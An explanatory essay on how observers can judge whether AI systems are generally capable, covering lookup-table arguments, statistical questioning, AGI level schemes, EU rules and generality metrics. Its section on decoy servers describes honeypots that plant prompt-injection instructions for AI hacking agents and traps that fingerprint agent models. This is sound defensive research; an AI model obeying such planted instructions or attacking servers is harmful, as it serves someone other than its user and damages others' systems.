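Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour and that its internal workings are irrelevant. He compares it to a man who woos someone by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. The comparison suggests that an observer could expose the machine by observing more of its behaviour.

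An examiner could expose a particular table by asking about this morning's news, which the programmers could not have recorded, or by talking past the agreed hour. Two examiners could also make the same remarks and compare the replies. But a larger or more carefully made table would survive each check. Block points out that the programmers could imitate a castaway who has heard no news for years, and that they could prepare for a longer test. Ben-Yami needs a fault that every such table would show, and it is hard to see what that could be within the agreed hour, when every reply is sensible by construction.

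The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the table-lookup machine is unintelligent. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to talk as she would. It runs a loop that reads a remark, updates the program's memory, replies and starts again. Compilers, which translate programs into a form computers can run, often "unroll" a loop by writing out each pass separately. Since the conversation lasts at most an hour and the number of possible remarks is finite, a compiler could in principle unroll the whole loop into a vast list of instructions of the form "if the examiner has said this, reply with that".

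That list is Block's table. Every step of the conversion leaves the replies unchanged, and McDermott finds no step at which intelligence would disappear. He argues that if the original program was intelligent, we cannot simply assume that the table is not.

However, the lack of a clear cut-off doesn't show that the two ends are alike. A heap of sand can lose one grain at a time until no heap remains. A defender of Block could also argue that filling in the table requires working out what Aunt Bertha would say in every possible conversation. The thinking would then happen before the examiner arrived, and the table would only play back the results. McDermott rules out tables that a team of actors composed because they would be recordings of the actors' thoughts, so he would need to explain why a recording of a program's work is different.

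Still, he is right that the line between a table and a program is hard to draw. Suppose the examiner gives the name Pradeep and later asks the machine to recall it. A pure table needs a separate set of entries for every name the examiner might have given, while a program that stores the name in a labelled slot needs only one. Each such shortcut makes the system smaller and less like a table. It is therefore more useful for an outside observer to ask how many answers a system would have to store in advance, and whether it has room for them.

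### The size of the table

Block considered an estimate that his machine would have to store 10^1500 conversations for an hour-long test, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible, whether or not anyone could build it. That is a fair argument against a definition, but an observer judging a real machine can also consider physical limits.

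The calculation in Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, starts from the rate at which speech carries information. English has roughly 5 bits per word, and people speak about 200 words a minute, which comes to about 17 bits a second. Each bit doubles the number of different things a speaker might have said, so one minute of free questioning allows about

2^(5 × 200) = 2^1000 ≈ 10^301

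conversations. Only the examiner's words need to count towards the minute, because a table can make do with one reply to each thing the examiner might say.

In his earlier paper, Shieber estimates that the observable universe could store at most about 10^184 bits, generously assuming one bit in every cube of space a Planck length (about 10^−35 metres) across. A table for one minute of questions would fill about 10^117 such universes, even if each entry took up only one bit.

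The same reasoning shows how soon a smaller store would run out. A store of B bits holds at most B entries, enough to cover log₂ B bits of questions. The results below for the two larger stores are Shieber's, and the result for the disk drive comes from the same formula.

| Store | Capacity in bits | Longest questioning it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| A one-terabyte disk drive | 8 × 10^12 | 2.6 seconds, or about 9 words |
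| A sphere one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre | 2 × 10^28 | 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words |
| The observable universe | 5 × 10^183 | 37 seconds, or about 122 words |

Shieber lowers the last figure to about 27 seconds, because answers from distant parts of the universe could not arrive in time even at the speed of light.

The estimate of 5 bits per word is rough, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would rise to only about 800 words, or four minutes of speech. McDermott instead allows the examiner to type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words, and calculates about 3 × 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn. On his count, a complete table could not cover even the first turn.

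### Questioning as statistical proof

Programmers could cheat without a complete table of answers by storing answers to the most likely questions and hoping the examiner asked no others. The examiner therefore needs a way to judge, from the answers to the questions asked, how the system would answer the far greater number that could have been asked.

Shieber borrows the idea of an *interactive proof* from theoretical computer science. It is a series of random challenges that a cheat might survive by luck, but the chance of that shrinks as the series goes on. He compares it to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, the patch almost certainly covers more than half the board.

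Suppose a system can answer at most half of all possible questions sensibly. The examiner draws k questions at random and passes the system if it answers at least three-quarters of them. The chance that it passes by luck is then less than

e^(−k/16).

The formula gives an upper limit of about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. The exact chance for 100 questions is about 1 in 3.5 million.

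A system that passes can therefore almost certainly answer more than half of all possible questions. If the questions last a minute, half of them is about 5 × 10^300, too many for the system to have stored the answers, so it must have some way of working them out. This reasoning holds only if the questions are unpredictable and the system's size is limited. Without the size limit, Block's machine would pass, and if the makers could predict the questions, a small table of answers would be enough.

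Real examiners return to familiar subjects instead of drawing questions at random from everything anyone could say, and a supplier can guess many of those subjects. But an examiner can build each question on the previous answer, which Shieber thinks could expose a cheat with far fewer questions than random sampling needs. For example, if the office agent explains why an invoice is wrong, the examiner can change one of the amounts and ask whether the explanation still holds.

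### What a record of answers can show

Someone who only reads the record of such a test has weaker evidence than the person who asked the questions. A transcript of 1,000 good answers could have come from a table with 1,000 entries, if the makers knew the questions in advance. Shieber gives the example of a "cooked demo", in which a presenter asks only questions that the system handles well. It looks the same to the audience as an honest test. Only the person who chose the questions knows that they were secret, so everyone else has to trust that person, as readers of a scientific paper trust the experimenters. A published exam has a similar weakness, since developers may have trained their system on the answers.

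Some records of a system's work come close to a real test. An example is a complete record of an office agent's work over a month, with no failures removed, in which it handled customer requests that its supplier could not predict. The observer also has to be sure that the agent had no secret help, because a system that passes each hard request to a human expert will look much more capable than it is.

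But a record of the agent's work covers only the requests it received, and customers may send little besides invoices. An examiner can find out sooner whether the agent is a specialist by choosing a request that a general system would probably manage and an invoice program would not, such as planning a colleague's leaving party within a budget. In terms of Bayes' rule, questioning lets the examiner look for evidence with a high likelihood ratio instead of waiting for it to turn up.

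### Compact systems that are still specialised

Ruling out a lookup table does not show that a system is general. Suppose an examiner asks a pocket calculator to multiply random pairs of eight-digit numbers. There are about 8 × 10^15 such pairs, and a table of all the products would fill roughly 50,000 one-terabyte drives. After a few hundred correct answers, the examiner can be sure that the calculator is computing the products, but it still can't do anything beyond arithmetic.

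As with a held-out test, the result covers only the kind of question the examiner asked. Shieber's argument concerns a test in which the examiner may raise any subject, but even that test covers only what a system can do in words. A system might discuss the manufacture of valve bodies well but be unable to run the machine tool. Shieber claims only to refute Block's argument that passing the test is not enough for intelligence. He does not claim to have shown that it is enough.

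To test general capability, an examiner has to vary the kind of task as well as the details of each task. Some tests of practical work do this by letting a judge design the task.

### Decoy servers that question their attackers

In computer security, a defender may want to know whether an attacker's commands to a server come from a fixed script or a language-model agent. A survey of decoy systems, *SoK* (2025), adds skilled humans as a third possibility. It describes scripted bots as high-volume and unsophisticated, while agents can change their strategy during an attack. Here too, the volume of traffic is a poor guide to the attacker's ability.

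In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe a honeypot they built at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks. A honeypot is a decoy server that attracts attackers so that researchers can study them. Theirs imitated a poorly secured machine that accepts remote logins. They ran it at ten internet addresses in various countries, gave it official-looking domain names and listed it on search engines that hackers use.

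The server's login messages, command outputs and files contained instructions planted for any language model that might read them. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, because the planted text is meant to make a model follow someone other than its user. One message offered a secret command that would work only with the name of the first US president. A script would ignore the message and send its next command, but an agent might send the secret command with "Washington". An agent that did so then received a request for a poem about its original purpose and goals.

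A curious human could also answer the questions, so the researchers timed the responses. In their own trials, agents often replied within about 1.5 seconds, which is too fast for most people to read a message and type an answer. The questions were still needed to tell agents from ordinary scripts, because about 96% of all interactions with the server were that fast, and nearly all of those came from scripts.

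The honeypot found very few agents. In the first few weeks, it recorded 813,202 attempts and six suspected agents. After three months, according to Reworr's post *Hunting for AI Hackers*, it had recorded 7,584,034 attempts. Seven suspected agents had passed only the questions, and one had also passed the timing check. By December 2025, Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 suspected agents, three of which had passed both checks.

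These numbers are hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, and the post lists measuring the method's accuracy as future work. If the questions wrongly flagged one interaction in a million, they would have produced about 17 false alarms by December 2025, more than the 14 suspected agents. At least one suspect was probably human, since it followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Ten of the 14 detections came from three addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers. The three that passed both checks are better evidence, although the one in the post averaged 1.6 seconds per response, close to the limit.

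The honeypot could also have missed agents. An agent that notices the planted instruction and ignores it looks just like a script, so a wrong answer or no answer is weak evidence that the visitor is a script. The question about the president is now public, so anyone could write a script that passes by storing that one answer. Reworr expects the planted text to need regular updates.

Researchers have since tried to detect agents by watching alone. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested programs that sort website visitors into people and bots by how they use the page. Two of the more sophisticated programs classified 39.1% and 34.5% of agents as people. A simpler one caught every agent, but it relied on accidental signs, such as a lack of scrolling and mouse movement, that a developer could easily remove.

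Fayolle (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, had more success by combining traces from the network connection, web requests and browser. The combined traces distinguished all six agents in the study from people and from one another, and the agents' attempts to disguise themselves often made them easier to detect. Watching can therefore be a good way to identify a known kind of software. But a browser's technical traces would be the same whether the agent using it could do one job or many.

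The latest work, *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), returns to questioning in a less obvious form. The paper points out that developers increasingly train agents to resist planted instructions. Its decoy services instead require the attacker to provide something informative before they hand over what it wants. For example, a service may release passwords only after the attacker has written a record explaining a change to the system. An agent that ignores planted instructions will still write the record because it needs the passwords, and different models write in recognisably different ways.

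They measure how informative a demand g is by

δ(g) = E[TV(g(A), g(B))],

averaged over pairs of different attackers A and B, where an attacker is a particular model in a particular harness. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both attackers respond in the same ways equally often and 1 if their responses never overlap. Suppose one attacker tries the password "admin" 90% of the time and "root" 10% of the time, while another tries them 80% and 20% of the time. The distance is 0.1, so a single login attempt reveals little about which attacker it is. A page of free text can reveal much more.

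With two of these traps, the researchers picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of cases, where guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. In a separate experiment, they identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. Agents told to give a false name still left useful evidence in their writing. Pasquini and colleagues call the method passive because the defender never questions the model directly. But the defender decides what the attacker must do to get the passwords, and so has much of the advantage that direct questioning would give.

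A defender who identifies an attacker's model and harness may be able to learn what else the attacker can do from other people's tests of the same combination. If the model is new or heavily modified, there may be no such tests, and the defender would have to give it more varied tasks to find out its range of abilities.

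## Measuring how broad and even a system's performance is

After testing a system on varied tasks, an examiner still has to judge its range from the results. Some schemes sort systems into categories described in words. Others calculate a number, which looks more precise but depends on which tasks someone chose and how they defined difficulty.

### Levels of performance and generality

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", one of the best-known schemes, which grades performance and generality separately. They define performance as how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target standard (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025).

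The scheme has five levels of performance. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a virtuoso narrow system, while the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were emerging general systems. An observer can therefore rate AlphaGo far above a chatbot for performance without calling it more general.

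Placing a system on the grid is hard because a general system has to reach a level's percentile on most tasks, so someone must list the tasks and decide which adults count as skilled at them. Suppose one system reaches the 95th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and is useless at the other 40, while another reaches the 49th percentile on all of them. Read literally, the scheme classes the first as an expert general system and the second as not even competent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly finds that the link from percentiles to levels needs more detail, and that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks.

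Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five degrees of generality instead of classifying systems as either narrow or general, because a forecast depends on how general a system is. A system at the first degree masters one task and can't transfer its ability even to closely related tasks. A system at the second masters a set of tasks with a common structure, such as board games. The third degree covers several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic, the fourth covers most domains of human thought, and the fifth covers all of them.

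They put AlphaGo at the first degree of generality and Waymo's self-driving car at the second, because driving combines several related tasks. The language models ChatGPT-3.5 (2022) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) are both at the third. Autonomy has its own scale, on which the car scores four out of five and ChatGPT-3.5 scores two. Separate scales are useful because someone who watches a car cross a city with nobody at the wheel might well think it is the more general machine.

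Five degrees are still too coarse to separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from ChatGPT-3.5, which have the same grade even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a web browser and finish longer jobs. The fourth degree also requires counting the domains of human thought, and there is no agreed list of them.

### The European Union's legal category

The European Union's AI Act needs a yes-or-no category because companies that offer a "general-purpose AI model" have legal duties that others don't, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The Act defines such a model as one that has "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, but it sets no test for either.

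The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can produce images or video from text.

The Commission thought it impractical to list every task a general model should be able to do. Developers can estimate training compute fairly easily, and training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. Language is on the list of outputs because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

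Neither condition measures breadth directly, so the guidelines allow exceptions. Under them, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, is not a general-purpose model if all it can do competently is transcribe speech or read text aloud. The same applies to models of that size that can only sharpen images, fill in damaged parts of images, compose music from written prompts or make sound effects. A chess program and a weather model of the same size are also out of scope, and they fail the condition on outputs as well. Conversely, a model below the threshold qualifies if it is unusually general. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

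Training compute, like output volume, can increase without making a system broader. A weather model trained with ten times as much compute may forecast better, but it will still only forecast the weather. Compute is a more reasonable guide to breadth for a model trained on a broad collection of text, because the training data already covers many subjects. Hard cases depend on whether a model can do "a wide range" of tasks, which the Commission's guidelines leave to judgement. The Commission says it may take benchmark results into account in future.

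Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, object that regulators choose compute and model size because both are easy to define and measure, although they are often poor proxies for harm. A model that writes children's stories and also screens job applicants poses two different risks, and its compute is a poor guide to either. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate a model's uses. Their objection is about risk, so compute might still be a tolerable proxy for range.

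A more direct test would measure what the model can do. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) designed one in *A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's position. The study breaks the legal definition into measurable parts and scores a model in four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Its procedure, Annotated Demand Levels, rates how much of an ability each test question demands, so an examiner can distinguish a failure on a hard question from a failure on an easy one.

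### Plotting success against difficulty

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, argue that a system can fail on harder problems and still be general, but that failures on a particular family of problems suggest specialisation. They give the example of a pocket calculator, which people would call a general machine for multiplication even though it fails when numbers are too long for its display. People wouldn't say the same of a calculator that could multiply only even numbers.

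In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues turned the idea into a measure that needs results from only one system. The first step is to give every test item a difficulty, h, such as the size of a maze or the number of digits in a multiplication problem. The second is to calculate the system's average success at each difficulty, ψ(h), which runs from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success. Plotting ψ(h) against h gives a curve that slopes downwards for most systems.

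The area under the curve is the system's *capability*:

P = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

A system that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 5 and at nothing harder has a capability of 5. So does one that gets half the items right at every difficulty from 0 to 10, and capability alone can't distinguish them. The next step is therefore to calculate the *first moment*, which weights each success by its difficulty:

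M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh.

Dividing M by P gives the average difficulty of the system's successes. If a system succeeds at everything up to difficulty P and nothing beyond, that average is P/2, so M is P²/2 and 2M equals P². No other pattern with the same capability has such a low M, because every success missed on the easy side has to reappear on the hard side. The *spread* measures how far the system is from that ideal pattern:

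S = √(2M − P²).

Generality is the reciprocal, 1/S. Here are four systems with the same capability.

| System | Results | P | M | S | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half right at every difficulty from 0 to 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| B | All right up to 4, then half right up to 6 | 5 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| C | All right up to 5, then nothing | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| D | Nothing up to 5, then all right up to 10 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

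System B's perfect stretch has an area of 4 and its half-right stretch has an area of 1, so P = 5. The perfect stretch contributes 8 to M and the half-right stretch contributes 5, so M = 13. Then 2M − P² = 26 − 25 = 1, so the spread is 1 and the generality is also 1.

An observer can make better predictions about a system with high generality. System C will do any task easier than 5, so its capability and a new task's difficulty are enough to forecast the result. They don't help with System A, which succeeds on half the items at every difficulty. System A might succeed at random, or it might be an office program that handles every invoice and no letters, with invoices making up half the items at each difficulty. Its curve would be the same in both cases, so the examiner has to break the results down by type of task to tell them apart.

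Capability and generality are independent enough that one should always report both. A toy robot that does everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has infinite generality because its spread is zero, and so does a brick, which fails equally at everything.

Hernández-Orallo's group tried the measure on people, animals and machines, using a rescaled version of generality that runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0 means the system does equally well at every difficulty, as System A does. In one experiment, 48 people and 12 computer programs were given series of letters to complete, with the difficulty of each series calculated from how much computation it takes to produce. Two of the programs, which worked by finding arithmetic progressions, had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of the kind they were built for but missed simple series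 built on other patterns. The measure detected this specialization without anyone sorting the series by type.

In another experiment, 496 people attempted 23 mazes of different difficulties. Their average generality was 0.31, and about 13% of them scored below zero, which means they did worse on the easier mazes. People who solved more mazes were neither more nor less general. The measure evidently reflects something other than overall success, although luck must account for some of the individual differences, since each person attempted only 23 mazes.

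Other formulas have the same name. The one in Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo's paper adds up how much a system's results vary among items of equal difficulty, then takes the reciprocal. System D gets the same result on all items of equal difficulty, so this formula gives it infinite generality even though it fails every easy task. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) credit their measure to the 2021 work but print a different formula, which measures how far successes lie from their average difficulty. That formula gives systems C and D the same generality, about 0.31. Anyone comparing published figures should check which formula produced them.

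### Who decides what is difficult

The generality score depends on how the examiner ranks tasks by difficulty. Suppose a system can do five kinds of task out of ten. Its generality is infinite if the examiner ranks those five as the easiest (System C), but 0.14 if the examiner ranks them as the hardest (System D). The system's answers are the same in both cases, so a supplier could make a specialist system look general by labelling every task the system can't do as "difficult".

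Fixing the scale before the test prevents that trick, but several scales may be defensible. Hernández-Orallo's group compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers into three species from petal and sepal measurements. On one scale, a flower was difficult if the flowers most like it belonged to other species. On another, it was difficult if a decision tree needed many steps to classify it. The most general program was a kind of decision tree on the first scale and a support vector machine, a completely different method, on the second.

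Varied tasks, such as planning a party and checking an invoice, often share no obvious property that measures their difficulty, as size does for mazes. One solution is to estimate difficulty from results, so that a task counts as hard if few systems manage it. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo did this for 41 Atari 2600 games using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the tasks' difficulty and the systems' ability together, from the pattern of successes and failures.

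*Tennis* ranked among the hardest games, yet weaker programs were more likely to succeed at it than stronger ones. This is probably because a program that never serves can't lose badly, so it could "succeed" while barely playing. Difficulties estimated this way also change with the set of systems tested, so an observer who uses last year's scale is comparing a new system with last year's systems.

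Human results give a steadier reference, but tasks that are hard for people may be easy for machines, and the reverse. A calculator that multiplies eight-digit numbers but can't recognise a cat would look like System D on a human scale. That description can be fair if the forecast is about human jobs, but it would be misleading about how the calculator works, since multiplication is the easiest thing it could do.

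### Profiles of abilities

Psychologists often score several abilities separately instead of putting every task on one scale of difficulty. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) do the same for AI in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major human intelligence tests follow.

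The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain covers narrower abilities. Storing memories, for instance, includes recalling a story later and remembering a user's corrections. The framework describes what to test but has no fixed set of questions, so an examiner can use any suitable ones. It leaves out physical skills and specialised job knowledge.

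A narrow system would score very little. AlphaFold would probably get nothing, and a pocket calculator could earn 2 points for arithmetic and perhaps another for speed. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with these results in each domain as a percentage of the points available:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
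| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40 | 40 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |

Newer models have since replaced both, so the table records how the profile changed over two years. Seven domains improved, as one would expect from a broad advance. But GPT-5 still scored zero for storing memories, which a forecaster could not have known from its total of 57 alone.

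Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different list. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It also has two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Each faculty would be tested with several kinds of task, using held-out tests that an independent party has checked. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms.

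Percentiles put all ten faculties on a common scale, but they can exaggerate small differences. If nearly everyone names between 97 and 99 out of 100 everyday objects, a system that names 96 ranks near the bottom. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties, and say it would probably do well in many real situations. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet that standard. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share is higher, but it can't be more than half. A machine that scores below the median in some faculties may therefore be no less general than most people.

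The profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems. They say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many of the better tests in other areas are public, so the answers may be in models' training data. They are working with academic researchers on new tests.

### Averages that expose weak spots

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the domain scores, which amounts to taking the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. Strength in one domain can then make up for complete failure in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general system needs an adequate level of every essential ability, because abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory. He proposes a family of averages called power means. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the power mean with exponent p is

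A(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).

When p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. The result approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to negative infinity.

Suppose a system scores 100 in five domains and 2 in the other five. Its arithmetic mean is (500 + 10)/10 = 51. Its geometric mean is the square root of 100 × 2, or about 14, and its harmonic mean is 10/(5/100 + 5/2), or about 4. A system that scores 20 in every domain gets 20 on all three averages, which puts it well behind the uneven system on the arithmetic mean but ahead on the geometric and harmonic means.

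| System | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five domains at 100, five at 2 | 51 | 14 | 4 |
| All ten domains at 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 |

The figures for the two GPT models are Fourati's, and his 58 for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' table. To get a single number, he averages the power means over every p from −1 to 1, which gives 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5. He also applied the method to four models from late 2025 or slightly earlier (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). For these he used 17 benchmarks instead of the ten domains, and he found uneven results there too.

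GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends heavily on how Fourati treats its score of zero for storing memories. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had used one percentage point instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39. He also considers an imaginary successor that scores 30 for storing memories and is otherwise identical. By the same arithmetic, its ordinary average would be only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55 instead of 16.

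Fourati supports the combined score by noting that GPT-5's score of 24 is close to the 18% its strongest version achieved on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, and that GPT-4's score of 7 is close to its 6% on a hard set of language problems. This is weak evidence because there are only two comparisons, and the percentage a system gets on any test depends on how hard the test's authors made it.

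A more basic problem with treating every domain as essential is that a weakness limits a system only on tasks that need the missing ability and offer no way around it. A person who is deaf but has full marks in the other nine domains would have an arithmetic mean of 90 and a geometric mean of zero, or 25 with Fourati's substitute for zero. Yet they could take on a huge range of unfamiliar work. For a forecast about particular jobs, it is better to look at the score in each domain and check which of the weak abilities those jobs require.

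*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is stricter within each ability and avoids averaging across abilities. It groups tests into families, such as memory or tool use, and records the system's worst result in each. To reach a given level, a system must pass that level's threshold in every family. This makes it hard for a good result on an easy test to mask a weakness. But one badly designed test can also lower a good system's rating, and this becomes more likely as examiners add tests.

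### Whether a set of tests is just another task

The choice of domains can matter more than the formula. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing and retrieving long-term memories as two domains. Merging them would give GPT-5 a memory score of 20 and leave nine domains. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 61, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54, because no domain would score zero any more. GPT-5 would look far more balanced even though its abilities had not changed.

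Developers can also prepare for a fixed list. Once they know that a benchmark consists of 50 particular kinds of task, doing those 50 becomes a single task, and a team can build a specialized system for it. Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with engineers who design sports robots. One engineer assumes that the sports will always be handball and badminton, and builds a robot that excels at those but fails at polo. Another designs a robot for all three sports, and it does well at each.

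The example shows the danger of a fixed list, but it supports their remedy less than they suggest. They define generality as average performance over the whole environment of tasks, and in the example that environment contains only three sports, including polo. The second robot succeeds at sports its engineer had in mind from the start, so the example doesn't show how it would do at a sport outside that set, such as fencing.

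Drawing fresh tasks at random from a large pool is a better defence, for the same reason that Shieber's questions had to be unpredictable. A good score is still no evidence about tasks outside the pool, so a claim about breadth should name the pool, for example "office tasks that a person can do at a computer in a day". Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring how efficiently a system learns something new, which is how François Chollet defines intelligence.

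### The objection that no system is general

Some critics think the search for general systems is misguided. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that human intelligence is specialised too, so people are a poor model of generality. A person can't follow a scent as well as a dog or multiply hundred-digit numbers as fast as a computer.

One version of the objection relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that, averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, no problem-solving method does better than any other. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo reply that real problems are not all equally likely. If very difficult problems are rarer, one system can be better than another overall, and it can be good at nearly everything up to some difficulty. Most of the problems in the theorems' average have no usable pattern and don't come up in anyone's job.

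In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue on philosophical grounds that intelligence is tied to particular tasks and contexts, and that no common scale can compare one agent's intelligence with another's. They regard intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its surroundings. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but none of them can do it alone. Similarly, they argue, people succeed with the help of language, tools and other people, and their performance generally doesn't carry over to a new context.

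The point about context is a good reason to state the conditions of every test and to repeat some tests under different conditions. But an observer need not fully accept the conclusion about comparison. If two programs work in the same office with the same files, and one does forty kinds of job while the other does only invoices, the first has greater breadth in that office, even if nobody can say whether an octopus is more intelligent than a crow.

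LeCun's point likewise leaves a difference of degree that matters for forecasts. A bookkeeper who loses their job to software can learn to manage a warehouse, although they will never have a dog's sense of smell. A valve-cutting line can't learn either job. Predicting how much human work a machine might take over requires knowing how much of that work it can do. The fact that both the machine and people fail at most of the tasks a mathematician could define doesn't affect the prediction.

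## What correlated scores across tasks show

Researchers can also give the same tests to many systems and check whether those that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. Psychologists have studied people in this way for over a century. Language models' scores have often correlated even more strongly across tests than people's, which can look like evidence that the models have general capability.

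### Spearman's general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests look quite different. He proposed that this was due to a single hidden quantity, which he called *g* for "general intelligence". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts how later researchers found the same tendency across many populations, cultures and sets of tests.

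The evidence comes from tables of correlations. A correlation of 1 between two tests means their scores rise and fall together perfectly, while 0 means they show no tendency to rise and fall together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) covers 591 models, and the table below includes three of its tests.

| | Arithmetic word problems | Statistics and algebra | European history |
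|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Statistics and algebra | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| European history | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1 |

Suppose that one hidden factor is the only reason these scores correlate. Each test then has a *loading*, λ, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Numbering the tests in the order of the table,

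λ₁λ₂ = 0.80, λ₁λ₃ = 0.68, λ₂λ₃ = 0.80.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives λ₁² = 0.68, so the word problems have a loading of about 0.82. History has the same loading, and statistics and algebra has a loading of about 0.97. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (the differences between the models' scores) that the factor accounts for. The squares are 0.68, 0.68 and 0.94, so the factor accounts for about 77% of the variance on average.

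Three tests give three correlations to explain and three loadings to choose, so a single factor usually fits perfectly. Twelve tests give 66 correlations but only 12 loadings, so a single factor may fit badly. If it does, the analyst has to add others.

Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. For the three tests above, the first component captures 84% of the variance. That is more than the factor's 77% because a component also includes some variation specific to each test, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable. The percentages also depend on the number of tests. Even if three tests were unrelated, the first component would capture a third of the variance.

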